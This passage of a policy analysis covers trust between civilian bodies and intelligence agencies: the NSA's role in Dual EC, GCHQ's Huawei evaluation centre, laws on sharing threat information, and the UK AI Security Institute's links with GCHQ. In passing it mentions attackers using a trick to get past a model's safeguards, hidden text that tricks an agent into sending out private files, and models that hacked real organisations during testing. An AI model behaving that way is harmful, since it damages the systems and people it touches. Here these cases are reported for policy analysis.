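NIST had some reason to trust the NSA, because the agency had improved earlier standards. In the 1970s it changed the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, which protected the standard from an attack that outside researchers discovered only years later. But the NSA also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every key. In the early 1990s the government openly promoted a telephone encryption chip, with two federal agencies to hold the master keys. Companies and some members of Congress opposed the chip, and it failed. Rivest argued that a back door for the government would need open political approval, which he doubted it would ever get.

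Dual EC came close to the kind of back door that some people defend, one that only their own side can use, because an attacker needed the secret number. But that number had only 78 digits, and the NSA had to keep it from foreign spies and from its own staff and contractors, which Snowden had just shown was hard to do.

### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee, a group of outside advisers, to find out what had gone wrong, and seven experts wrote individual reports for it. They learned that NIST had no elliptic curve experts on staff when it adopted Dual EC. Its staff concentrated on the generators they understood and deferred to the NSA on Dual EC, which they didn't. NIST employees told the experts that they had asked themselves whether Dual EC had a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

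The committee concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It urged NIST to hire more specialists, use outside experts and choose standards through open competitions where possible. It also wanted NIST's leaders to seek changes to the requirement to work with the NSA wherever that requirement kept NIST from developing the best standards. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other current standard, and to treat a refusal to answer as a reason to replace the standards the agency had shaped.

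The NSA sent nobody to the experts' main meeting. It also had to approve the release of its correspondence with NIST, and the experts wrote their reports without most of the original documents. They relied heavily on NIST's own account, which they found candid. NIST told them it would now credit all the NSA's contributions in the standards themselves. It finalized its new procedures in March 2016.

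### The centre in Banbury

British telephone and broadband companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, and the government worried about depending on a Chinese supplier. In November 2010, Huawei opened a testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, Huawei owned the centre and paid its costs, but all staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

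Huawei supplied its equipment and source code. The centre's staff searched the equipment and code for flaws, and built copies of customers' networks to see how the products behaved together. They reported to the telephone companies, the NCSC and Huawei's engineers, and helped the engineers with repairs. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and had completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

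An oversight board, set up in 2014, reported each year to the National Security Adviser, the Prime Minister's senior official on security. Ciaran Martin, who headed the NCSC and sat on GCHQ's board, chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. Other members came from government departments and telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers and directed its research into testing tools.

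### The reports of 2018 and 2019

In its 2017 annual report, the board still judged that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it lowered this to "limited assurance", for two main reasons. One was that Huawei's products contained other companies' software, some of it critical to security, that would lose its existing support in 2020, often years before Huawei planned to retire the products.

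The other, more basic reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it inspected was the code in use. To confirm this, an inspector has to repeat the process that converts source code into the binary software that runs on a machine, and Huawei's process was too disorderly for the centre to repeat. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre managed it for a single product, but a year later no British company had been able to install that version.

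The board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and finding no material progress since the previous year. In 2018 the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to telephone companies, and some serious flaws it had reported before remained in newer versions. An attacker with enough access could have used such flaws to read users' traffic or shut down part of a network. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, which the board regarded as an initial budget for activities the company had yet to specify.

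The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, replied that the findings confirmed that the company's equipment had no back doors, according to Huawei (2019). The board had not ruled out back doors, and could hardly have done so when the centre could not be sure it was reading the right code. A hostile state can also use an accidental flaw just as well as one it planted.

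Telephone companies used the reports' lists of flaws to manage their own networks. Ministers learned through the National Security Adviser that future Huawei products would be hard to make safe, just as companies were planning their 5G networks. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called the 2019 findings the most detailed concerns any government had yet publicly expressed about Huawei's security, and thought they strengthened American warnings.

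The NCSC still considered the testing centre the best way to manage the risk, and took the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the system worked. But in July 2020 the government banned companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. US sanctions that threatened Huawei's supply of chips prompted the decision. The centre's reports had already made it hard to argue that Britain could cope with another set of unfamiliar components.

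### Whether the centre was independent

Commsrisk, a site about risk in the telephone industry, described the centre's work as a "supposedly independent" assessment because Huawei paid for it. The board responded with an annual audit by the accountants Ernst & Young, which the government paid for. The auditors looked at whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, test plans or reports. They had no major concerns in the 2018 report, and their few criticisms were mostly about record-keeping. The centre's own findings are better evidence of its independence, because a company that controlled its inspectors would not have let them embarrass it year after year.

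However, the auditors tested the centre's independence from Huawei, not from GCHQ. The board agreed that they would not judge the overall arrangement, the staff's technical ability or the security of the building and its computers. GCHQ reviewed the technical work, although it also chose the managers and directed some of the research.

GCHQ also spies on foreign communications, and telephone companies in many other countries use Huawei equipment, so a flaw that Huawei did not know about could have been useful to GCHQ. Reporting flaws to Huawei's engineers limited the temptation to use them, since the company could then repair them for all its customers.

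### Why one arrangement earned more trust

GCHQ's role in the Huawei centre was public, but the NSA's role in Dual EC was hidden from most of the people who relied on it. NIST's standard listed two NIST employees as its authors, and Bernstein and colleagues found no public document from the time that named the NSA as the source of Dual EC. If users had known, they would have had a reason to ask about the constants much sooner.

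The board also published results that were awkward for everyone involved. All its members, including Huawei's executive, agreed to the 2018 and 2019 reports, and neither report had a confidential annex. By contrast, NIST handled objections to Dual EC informally and kept such poor records that it later struggled to show why it had made its decisions.

Outsiders could check Dual EC more easily than Huawei's products, which only the centre's cleared staff could examine in full. University researchers found the bias, and Shumow and Ferguson could demonstrate the danger from the published formula alone. Their work achieved little for six years because NIST was free to ignore it. The Huawei findings, by contrast, went to telephone companies that could change their networks and ministers who could restrict the supplier.

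The two cases differed most in the agencies' interests. The NSA had designed the standard it was recommending, and a hidden weakness would help it to read other people's messages. GCHQ was looking for faults in Huawei's equipment, on networks that Britain depended on. It might have wanted to keep a few of those faults secret, but it had little to gain from declaring the equipment safe when it was not.

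AI testing resembles both cases in some ways. An agency that tests a company's model is in much the same position as GCHQ was with Huawei, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the model themselves. But the agency may also find software flaws with the model's help, or weaknesses in the model's safeguards, that are more useful to its spies if nobody fixes them. It will be more tempted to keep them secret when it uses the models it tests, as the NSA now does, and outsiders will find this secrecy harder to notice if the civilian institute cannot publish its own results.

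An AI institute therefore needs enough skilled staff to repeat an agency's tests and reject its advice. It should also agree in advance which flaws the agency must report to the developer, and how soon. NIST had no such agreement for Dual EC and nobody on staff who could have checked the mathematics.

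## Laws that allow and limit sharing between civilian and intelligence bodies

An agreement on which findings an agency must report, like the one NIST lacked with the NSA, helps only if the law allows the agency to share them. British and American law permits most of the exchanges that an AI institute and an intelligence agency would want. But legislators wrote almost none of it with AI in mind, and the protection a company gets can depend on which office it contacts first.

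Suppose an American AI company discovers that hackers, probably working for a foreign state, have used its model to write malicious code and break into hospital computers in Britain and the United States. The company writes a report listing the internet addresses the hackers used and the software flaw they exploited. The report also includes their account details, extracts from their conversations with the model, the trick they used to get past its safeguards, and a description of how the company caught them, which would be useful to its competitors. The company wants to warn AISI and CAISI, and to find out whether GCHQ or the NSA knows who the hackers are.

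### From the company to the institute

In Britain, AISI can ask for the report but has no statutory power to demand it. The main limit on the company is data protection law. Account details and conversations are personal data, even when they belong to a foreign hacker, so the company needs a lawful basis for passing them on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this easier by recognising national security and the detection of crime as legitimate interests, which the company need not weigh against the user's interests. The company must still send no more than the purpose requires.

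Once AISI has the report, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. AISI could refuse because the company supplied it in confidence. It could also argue that release would harm national security or the company's commercial interests, but then it would have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications providers may voluntarily tell the government about their customers and the contents of their messages. Whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. It allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten life, which might include an attack on a hospital, but a cautious lawyer would want a firmer legal basis for sharing.

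The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides other laws when a company shares "cyber threat indicators" to protect computer systems. The company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In return, the act protects the company from liability and exempts what it shares from federal and state disclosure laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Companies may also warn one another without breaking antitrust law. Sharing does not waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, and regulators may not use the information against a company's lawful activities.

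However, a company reporting to the federal government must normally use a process run by DHS to gain protection from lawsuits. DHS then passes the information to other departments, including Commerce, which houses CAISI, and Defense, which houses the NSA. Writing to DHS may therefore be the legally safest way to tell CAISI about the hackers. The act also lets the president name a second entry point, but it explicitly excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA, evidently because Congress did not want companies to report directly to a spy agency.

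### Whether the 2015 act is in force, and what it covers

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. It originally ran for ten years and lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived and extended it through short-term measures. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) describes the latest one. If the act lapses again, companies may continue to share information, but its protections will not cover new exchanges, as was the case during the 2025 gap (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*). Reports that companies sent while the act was in force will remain protected.

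Practitioners disagree about how much harm the uncertainty does. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has not seen "too much change". But Daniel suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from starting. Both accounts could be true, since established members can rely on existing contracts and habits. AI developers are more like the new organisations, because many of them are new to this kind of exchange.

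The act does not specifically address AI, so coverage depends on its general definitions. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify something like a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or the channel through which attackers control malicious code. It must relate to a threat to a computer system or the data on it. The table applies the definitions to items an AI developer might report. A court might disagree with some of these interpretations of the act's wording.

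| Item in a developer's report | Does the 2015 act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Address of a server that controls malicious code | Yes |
| Software flaw that a model helped attackers to find | Yes |
| Hidden text that tricks an AI agent into sending out private files | Very probably, as a method of exploiting a vulnerability |
| Mass questioning of a model in order to train a copy of it | Unclear |
| Trick that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen | Probably not, if the danger is to people and no computer system is at risk |
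| Test score showing that a model can break into networks | Probably not, because it describes an ability and no particular threat |

Developers call the mass questioning a distillation attack. The act may not cover it, because the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, and copying a model through its answers may involve no break-in. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the law would benefit from mentioning distillation attacks.

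Most of the hospital report would qualify, including the addresses, the flaw and the malicious code. The trick that defeated the model's safeguards probably would too, because it helped the hackers attack a computer system. If they had used the same trick to ask about nerve agents, the company could not rely on the act, so the act, which offers the best legal protection, covers only part of CAISI's work.

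After the president ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI security flaws, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies in June 2026 to check that the act would protect whatever they contributed. It also warned that someone might later subpoena the data.

### From the institute to the intelligence agency

Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* gives AISI a very broad power to pass on the hospital report. It lets any person give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help the agency carry out any of its functions, and the information need not concern terrorism. The disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or "any other restriction on the disclosure of information (however imposed)", so AISI could lawfully give GCHQ a copy even if it had promised to keep the report to itself.

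Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, tax officials, who work under strict confidentiality rules, may give an intelligence service the information it requests after only "a basic explanation" of why the service needs it. But section 19 permits disclosure without requiring it, so AISI can refuse such a request to keep the company's trust.

GCHQ's own powers also limit what it may receive. Its two main functions under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* are gathering intelligence from communications and equipment, and advising on the protection of information. It may gather intelligence only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to prevent or detect serious crime. Its director must ensure that it obtains no more information than its functions require. GCHQ could easily justify receiving a report on foreign hackers attacking hospitals,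 but it would be very hard to justify receiving a copy of every British user's conversations in case some proved useful.

Section 19 does not override data protection law or the main prohibitions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception. The intelligence services have their own data protection rules in part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018. These rules require that the data GCHQ holds is relevant and not excessive, and that GCHQ keeps it no longer than necessary. But GCHQ can set aside most of them where national security requires it. A minister's certificate counts as conclusive evidence of that need, although people directly affected can appeal to a tribunal.

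British law also does little to separate GCHQ's defensive work from its spying. Section 19 allows a service to use information obtained for one function for any of its other functions, and part 4 permits a new use if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. For example, the company might report the hospital flaw so that the NCSC can warn hospitals, and GCHQ's spies might then use the flaw to enter a foreign network. Only internal policy and outside oversight could prevent this.

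In the United States, Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, gives CAISI less choice about sharing information than AISI has. It requires the heads of all departments to give the director of national intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless the law or the president excludes it. CAISI therefore cannot promise a company that no intelligence agency will see its report.

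CAISI is still bound by the Trade Secrets Act, under which a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority must be fired and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The company's description of how it caught the hackers would almost certainly count as confidential. The act does not specify whether giving it to another agency is a disclosure, so a careful official would want the company's written consent or a clear legal instruction.

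The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about American citizens and permanent residents that they look up by name or another personal identifier. To share such a record, CAISI would need the person's consent or one of the act's exceptions, such as a "routine use" that the agency has announced publicly. The act would not protect foreign hackers, but it could protect an American whose account they had stolen.

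Executive Order 12333 further limits the NSA, which may collect, keep and pass on information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers most American companies as well as citizens, so the developer itself has some protection.

If the report arrived through DHS, the 2015 act also limits agencies to using it for cybersecurity, preventing death or serious economic harm, and pursuing certain crimes, including espionage. Read literally, this bars the NSA from using the hospital flaw for its own break-ins, a protection section 19 does not provide. But outsiders would find a violation very hard to detect, because the NSA could say it had found the flaw independently.

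### From the intelligence agency back to the company

Now suppose both agencies recognise the hackers, and GCHQ has intercepted messages in which they plan to attack more hospitals the following week. GCHQ may disclose this if doing so is necessary for its functions or for criminal proceedings. Its functions include advising organisations and the public "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", so it can tell AISI, the hospitals and the American company.

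The Official Secrets Act 1989 limits what AISI can then tell the company. AISI's staff are civil servants, who commit a crime if they make a damaging disclosure of intelligence information without authority. For members of the intelligence services, and for others whom a minister has formally notified, any unauthorised disclosure is a crime, even if it does no damage. An employee of the company who received the information in confidence could also commit an offence by knowingly making a damaging disclosure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An AISI researcher who wants to warn the company must therefore find out which details GCHQ has cleared for release.

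The public will probably learn very little about AISI's joint work with GCHQ. GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act, and section 23 of the act exempts information held by other public bodies if it came from GCHQ, directly or indirectly, or relates to it. Officials do not have to weigh the public interest before withholding this information. People may be able to obtain an evaluation that AISI carries out alone, but much of the record of a joint project would be exempt.

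When a company reports a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, Executive Order 13526 normally lets the NSA tell cleared staff at CAISI who the hackers are. NSA reports usually replace an American company's name with a general description unless the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence. CAISI could easily guess which company had reported the hospital attack, but someone at another agency might not be able to. Information about nuclear weapons falls under separate, stricter secrecy law.

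Company employees without clearances will need a tearline, an unclassified version of the intelligence. The 2015 act requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information in both classified and unclassified form. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS's automated system can carry indicators that came from a classified operation if the information itself is unclassified. For example, a company might receive the address of a malicious website without learning how the NSA found it.

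American law punishes leaks more severely than British law does. In the United States, disclosing secrets about intercepted communications can bring ten years in prison. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities from people who request it.

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to hide errors, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also cannot classify a company's own discovery just because the NSA has confirmed it, unless the government controls the information. The company could usually still publish what it found, as long as it left out what the NSA told it.

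### What voluntary agreements cannot compel

The government has far more power to share the hospital report between agencies than to make the company write one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War, to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and the federal government has since relied mainly on voluntary agreements with companies.

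Officials can write voluntary agreements in weeks, revise them as models change, and use them to cover matters that no statute mentions, such as access to a model still in development. A company that has chosen to cooperate may also explain an odd result over the phone, which it would hesitate to do if a regulator might use the conversation against it.

An agreement binds only those who sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish test results. It finds similar gaps in the voluntary testing scheme that the president ordered in June 2026. A voluntary arrangement cannot require a company to look for hackers, report them by a deadline or remain a partner after a dispute. A promise of secrecy also cannot stop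 a court from ordering the company to produce its records.

Britain depends on goodwill for access to AI models before their release. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to these models. The minister listed efforts ranging from a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland to talks at the United Nations. These efforts succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models. A government with a legal right to test the models would not have needed to work so hard to keep its access, although that right would be difficult to enforce against companies based in California.

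Mandatory reporting might also produce worse reports. A company that must report every incident has an incentive to define "incident" narrowly and let its lawyers write the reports. For a warning like the hospital one, a modest change to American law would probably help more. Congress could protect reports made directly to CAISI and extend the legal definitions to cover dangerous biological and chemical uses of AI. Companies would then have one less reason to stay silent, but reporting would remain voluntary, so a company determined to hide a problem could still do so.

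### Bills before Parliament and Congress

In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle proposed a statutory code that would oblige AI companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Kyle became technology secretary that July. The party's manifesto also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 included no separate AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

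The closest substitute is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026. It would strengthen the duty of essential services to report cyberattacks. A hospital hit by the hackers might have to report the attack, but the AI company whose model they used would not have to. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill so that organisations identify and report AI "near misses", but did not commit to a particular amendment or to new powers for AISI.

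In the United States, two bills by Senator Gary Peters would extend the 2015 act to 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other would also protect companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a similar extension with selected changes, but Roll Call reported in October 2026 that the full House had not voted on it. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked any long renewal that does not ban government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. To get around this, banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to put the extension into the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

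Paul will lose the chair in January 2027 because Democrats won the Senate in November. Peters is retiring, so a different chair will have to push for renewal. Daniel favours a medium-length renewal of the current text to give Congress time to update it for AI. That seems sensible, since another lapse would do immediate harm and the new definitions need careful work.

Other proposals would make testing mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would require evaluations of certain AI models before companies deploy them. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines security testing and transparency for the most advanced models. Neither had become law when the Congressional Research Service described them in July 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

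California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law defines these mainly as incidents involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model. If the hackers only copied thousands of patients' records, the company might not have to report it to the state, and could still choose whether to tell CAISI.

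## The UK AI Security Institute, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

British law lets AISI give GCHQ almost anything it learns about a model, but rarely requires it to. How much the two share therefore depends mainly on who works where and on what ministers ask them to do together. National security officials have advised AISI since before it became an institute, and the government later added joint work with defence scientists, the Home Office and the NCSC. The public can see some of the appointments and projects, but very little of what the staff tell one another.

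### From taskforce to security institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to build its own expertise in advanced AI. The taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, named an advisory board that included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Other members included Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security; and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Two months later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

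In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, Kyle's department said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

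The department also announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the risks of the most advanced models. Dstl has its headquarters at Porton Down, where British scientists have studied chemical and biological weapons for more than a century. Unlike most computer scientists, its staff can judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would help someone make one.

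A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The government was also tackling this problem with a ban on AI tools designed to make such images. The Home Office can tell AISI what offenders are doing, much as an intelligence agency can tell it what foreign hackers are doing.

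Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. The 2023 advisory board is evidence for Hogarth's claim. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research into whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and how they influence people's views, so it had not narrowed its work to weapons and crime. But leaving out bias was a real choice, because a biased model can do serious harm if the police or the army use it to decide whom to watch.

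### Who leads AISI

Adam Beaumont of GCHQ ran AISI as interim director until August 2026. For much of Beaumont's tenure, Jade Leung, who had previously led a team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Between them, the two had personal contacts at GCHQ, Downing Street and OpenAI. AISI also says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people with experience in "the national security community".

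Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, and Nate Burnikell now lead the institute. They signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November. Leung gave up both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but remains AISI's vice-chair and is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Taskforce is a new unit at the centre of government, separate from the 2023 taskforce. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

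When Beaumont left, AISI lost its most senior known link to GCHQ. Its links to the Prime Minister have probably strengthened, since two of its former leaders now work for or advise the taskforce.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

AISI and GCHQ also belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a research partnership the government launched in November 2024. Sims's *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists other members, including the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs technology programmes. LASR began as a small operation. The government put in £8.22 million, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, and invited companies to add more.

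The laboratory's mission is to reduce risks "to and from AI", according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. A risk to AI might be a spy tampering with the training data of a military image recognition system so that it overlooks one type of vehicle. As an example of a risk from AI, Pat McFadden, the minister who announced the laboratory, cited North Korea's attempts to use AI to write malicious software faster and to scan other people's systems for weaknesses. AISI mostly studies what models can do and how well their safeguards work, so its work overlaps with the laboratory's on attacks that use AI, but protecting AI systems from attackers is closer to the NCSC's traditional job.

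A partnership like this lets an intelligence agency use university researchers without giving them secrets. GCHQ could ask for work on a particular weakness without revealing that it had seen a foreign state exploit it. The researchers could publish their results, and GCHQ would get an answer from people it might not have been able to hire. But the researchers could not know whether GCHQ wanted to repair the weakness in British systems or use it against foreign ones. Users of Dual EC faced the same uncertainty about the NSA's intentions, although they did not know that the agency was involved.

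Neither Sims nor the Turing Institute describes a particular project or says which partner does what.

### What the public can and cannot see

Beaumont's appointment is the clearest public example of someone moving between GCHQ and AISI. AISI does not say how many of its other staff came from intelligence agencies, whether any of them still work for one, or how many of its researchers have moved to one. Some secrecy is normal because intelligence agencies rarely name their employees, but AISI could publish totals without identifying anyone.

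The government has been more open about the subjects of joint work. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI were helping to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) connects the work to a series of cases in which models hacked real organisations during testing. AISI has studied how agents behave and the NCSC has experience in managing attacks on computer networks, so their expertise is complementary.

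In these announcements, the government does not say how the joint work is done, including whether GCHQ writes secret test tasks for AISI, which AISI staff have clearances, or whether GCHQ receives AISI's full results or only the public summaries. The government has also announced nothing like the annual reports on the Huawei centre.

Secret reporting is the hardest part to assess. AISI's letter of November 2026 became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, which suggests that ministers also receive advice that stays private. A secret paper combining AISI's test results with GCHQ's intercepts may well exist, but information law would probably keep it from the public.

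### Cheap models and a rise in attacks

In 2026 AISI and the NCSC each published part of a warning about cheap hacking tools. AISI's part reported its measurement that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, therefore got about the same hacking ability as the leading companies' closed models from roughly November 2025 to February 2026.

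In May 2025 the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, increasing attacks on systems without the latest security updates. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. The agency's review *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) added that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups wanted, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

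When the NCSC launched that review on November 3, its head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, a sign of how many AI was finding. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

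Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in, the main one being Artex. Security testers had originally built these programs to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The NCSC said that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models" or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

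The two November statements seem to conflict, but the annual review covered the year to the end of August and may have missed the increase. The experts may also have been talking about attacks on flaws that AI had newly discovered, while the later warning concerned old weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections between programs. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Some of that increase may reflect better detection, since investigators are more likely to recognise an attacker's use of AI once they have been told what to look for, but better detection alone is unlikely to explain a jump that large.

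AISI's measurements add a forecast to the NCSC's account. If the gap between closed and open models also applies to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability AISI reported in April 2026, attackers could expect an open model of similar strength between August and November. The attacks that began rising in September may therefore have relied mostly on weaker models, with a larger increase in ordinary criminals' abilities still to come. The estimate is rough, because AISI based the gap on a few models and Mythos was an unusually big advance. It also matters less for attackers who buy stolen access to a closed model, since they do not have to wait for an open one.

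The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs also made a lot of noise on a network, so defenders could spot them easily, although future versions may be quieter. Without these findings, a high test score might persuade a hospital manager that defence is hopeless. A manager who knew both the score and the findings would fix the old weaknesses quickly and not rely on future attacks being easy to spot.

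No published source shows that AISI and the NCSC put their evidence together in this way. Martin's account of the November warning mentions no AISI measurements, and the three authors it names all work for the NCSC. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of the threat up to 2028, lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The NCSC also takes expert advice from elsewhere in government, so AISI's results could easily have reached its analysts, but the description of sources does not name AISI. The public evidence does not show whether the two organisations cooperate closely or only read what the other publishes.

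An attack in late November offers a chance to do better. It forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, and he ordered an urgent investigation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Investigators will have records of what the attackers did on the network. AISI could test which models can carry out the same tasks, and GCHQ could check whether a known group had been using those models. The Prime Minister's Office did not say whether AISI was taking part in the investigation.

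### The case for close ties

By working with AISI, GCHQ benefits from the institute's access to models before their release, which companies might refuse to give an intelligence agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can then fix. GCHQ and the NCSC can also learn what new models can do before attackers can use them, if AISI and the companies agree to share the test results.

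AISI can hire people whom GCHQ cannot, because GCHQ accepts only British citizens and much AI talent comes from abroad. Some researchers would also never work for an intelligence agency. In return, GCHQ and the NCSC can help AISI make its tests realistic. The government has already used advanced models for defence in two pilot projects, which helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. People who know the models' strengths can make such searches more productive.

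Ministers also need test results and intelligence to reach them together. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to the officials who coordinate national security. The November letter shows how quickly AISI can now reach the top of government. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records that Burnham received the letter on a Sunday and read parts of it to the committee the next day. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, where ministers could discuss a test result and an intelligence report at the same meeting.

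A single route has a weakness too. If AISI's results reach the public only with the approval of people who work closely with the Prime Minister, the government can delay embarrassing results. Burnham had reasons to publish this letter, because it supported the call for an international agreement on AI. A letter criticising the government's own use of AI would be a better test of AISI's independence.

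### AI Now's objection to the defence ties

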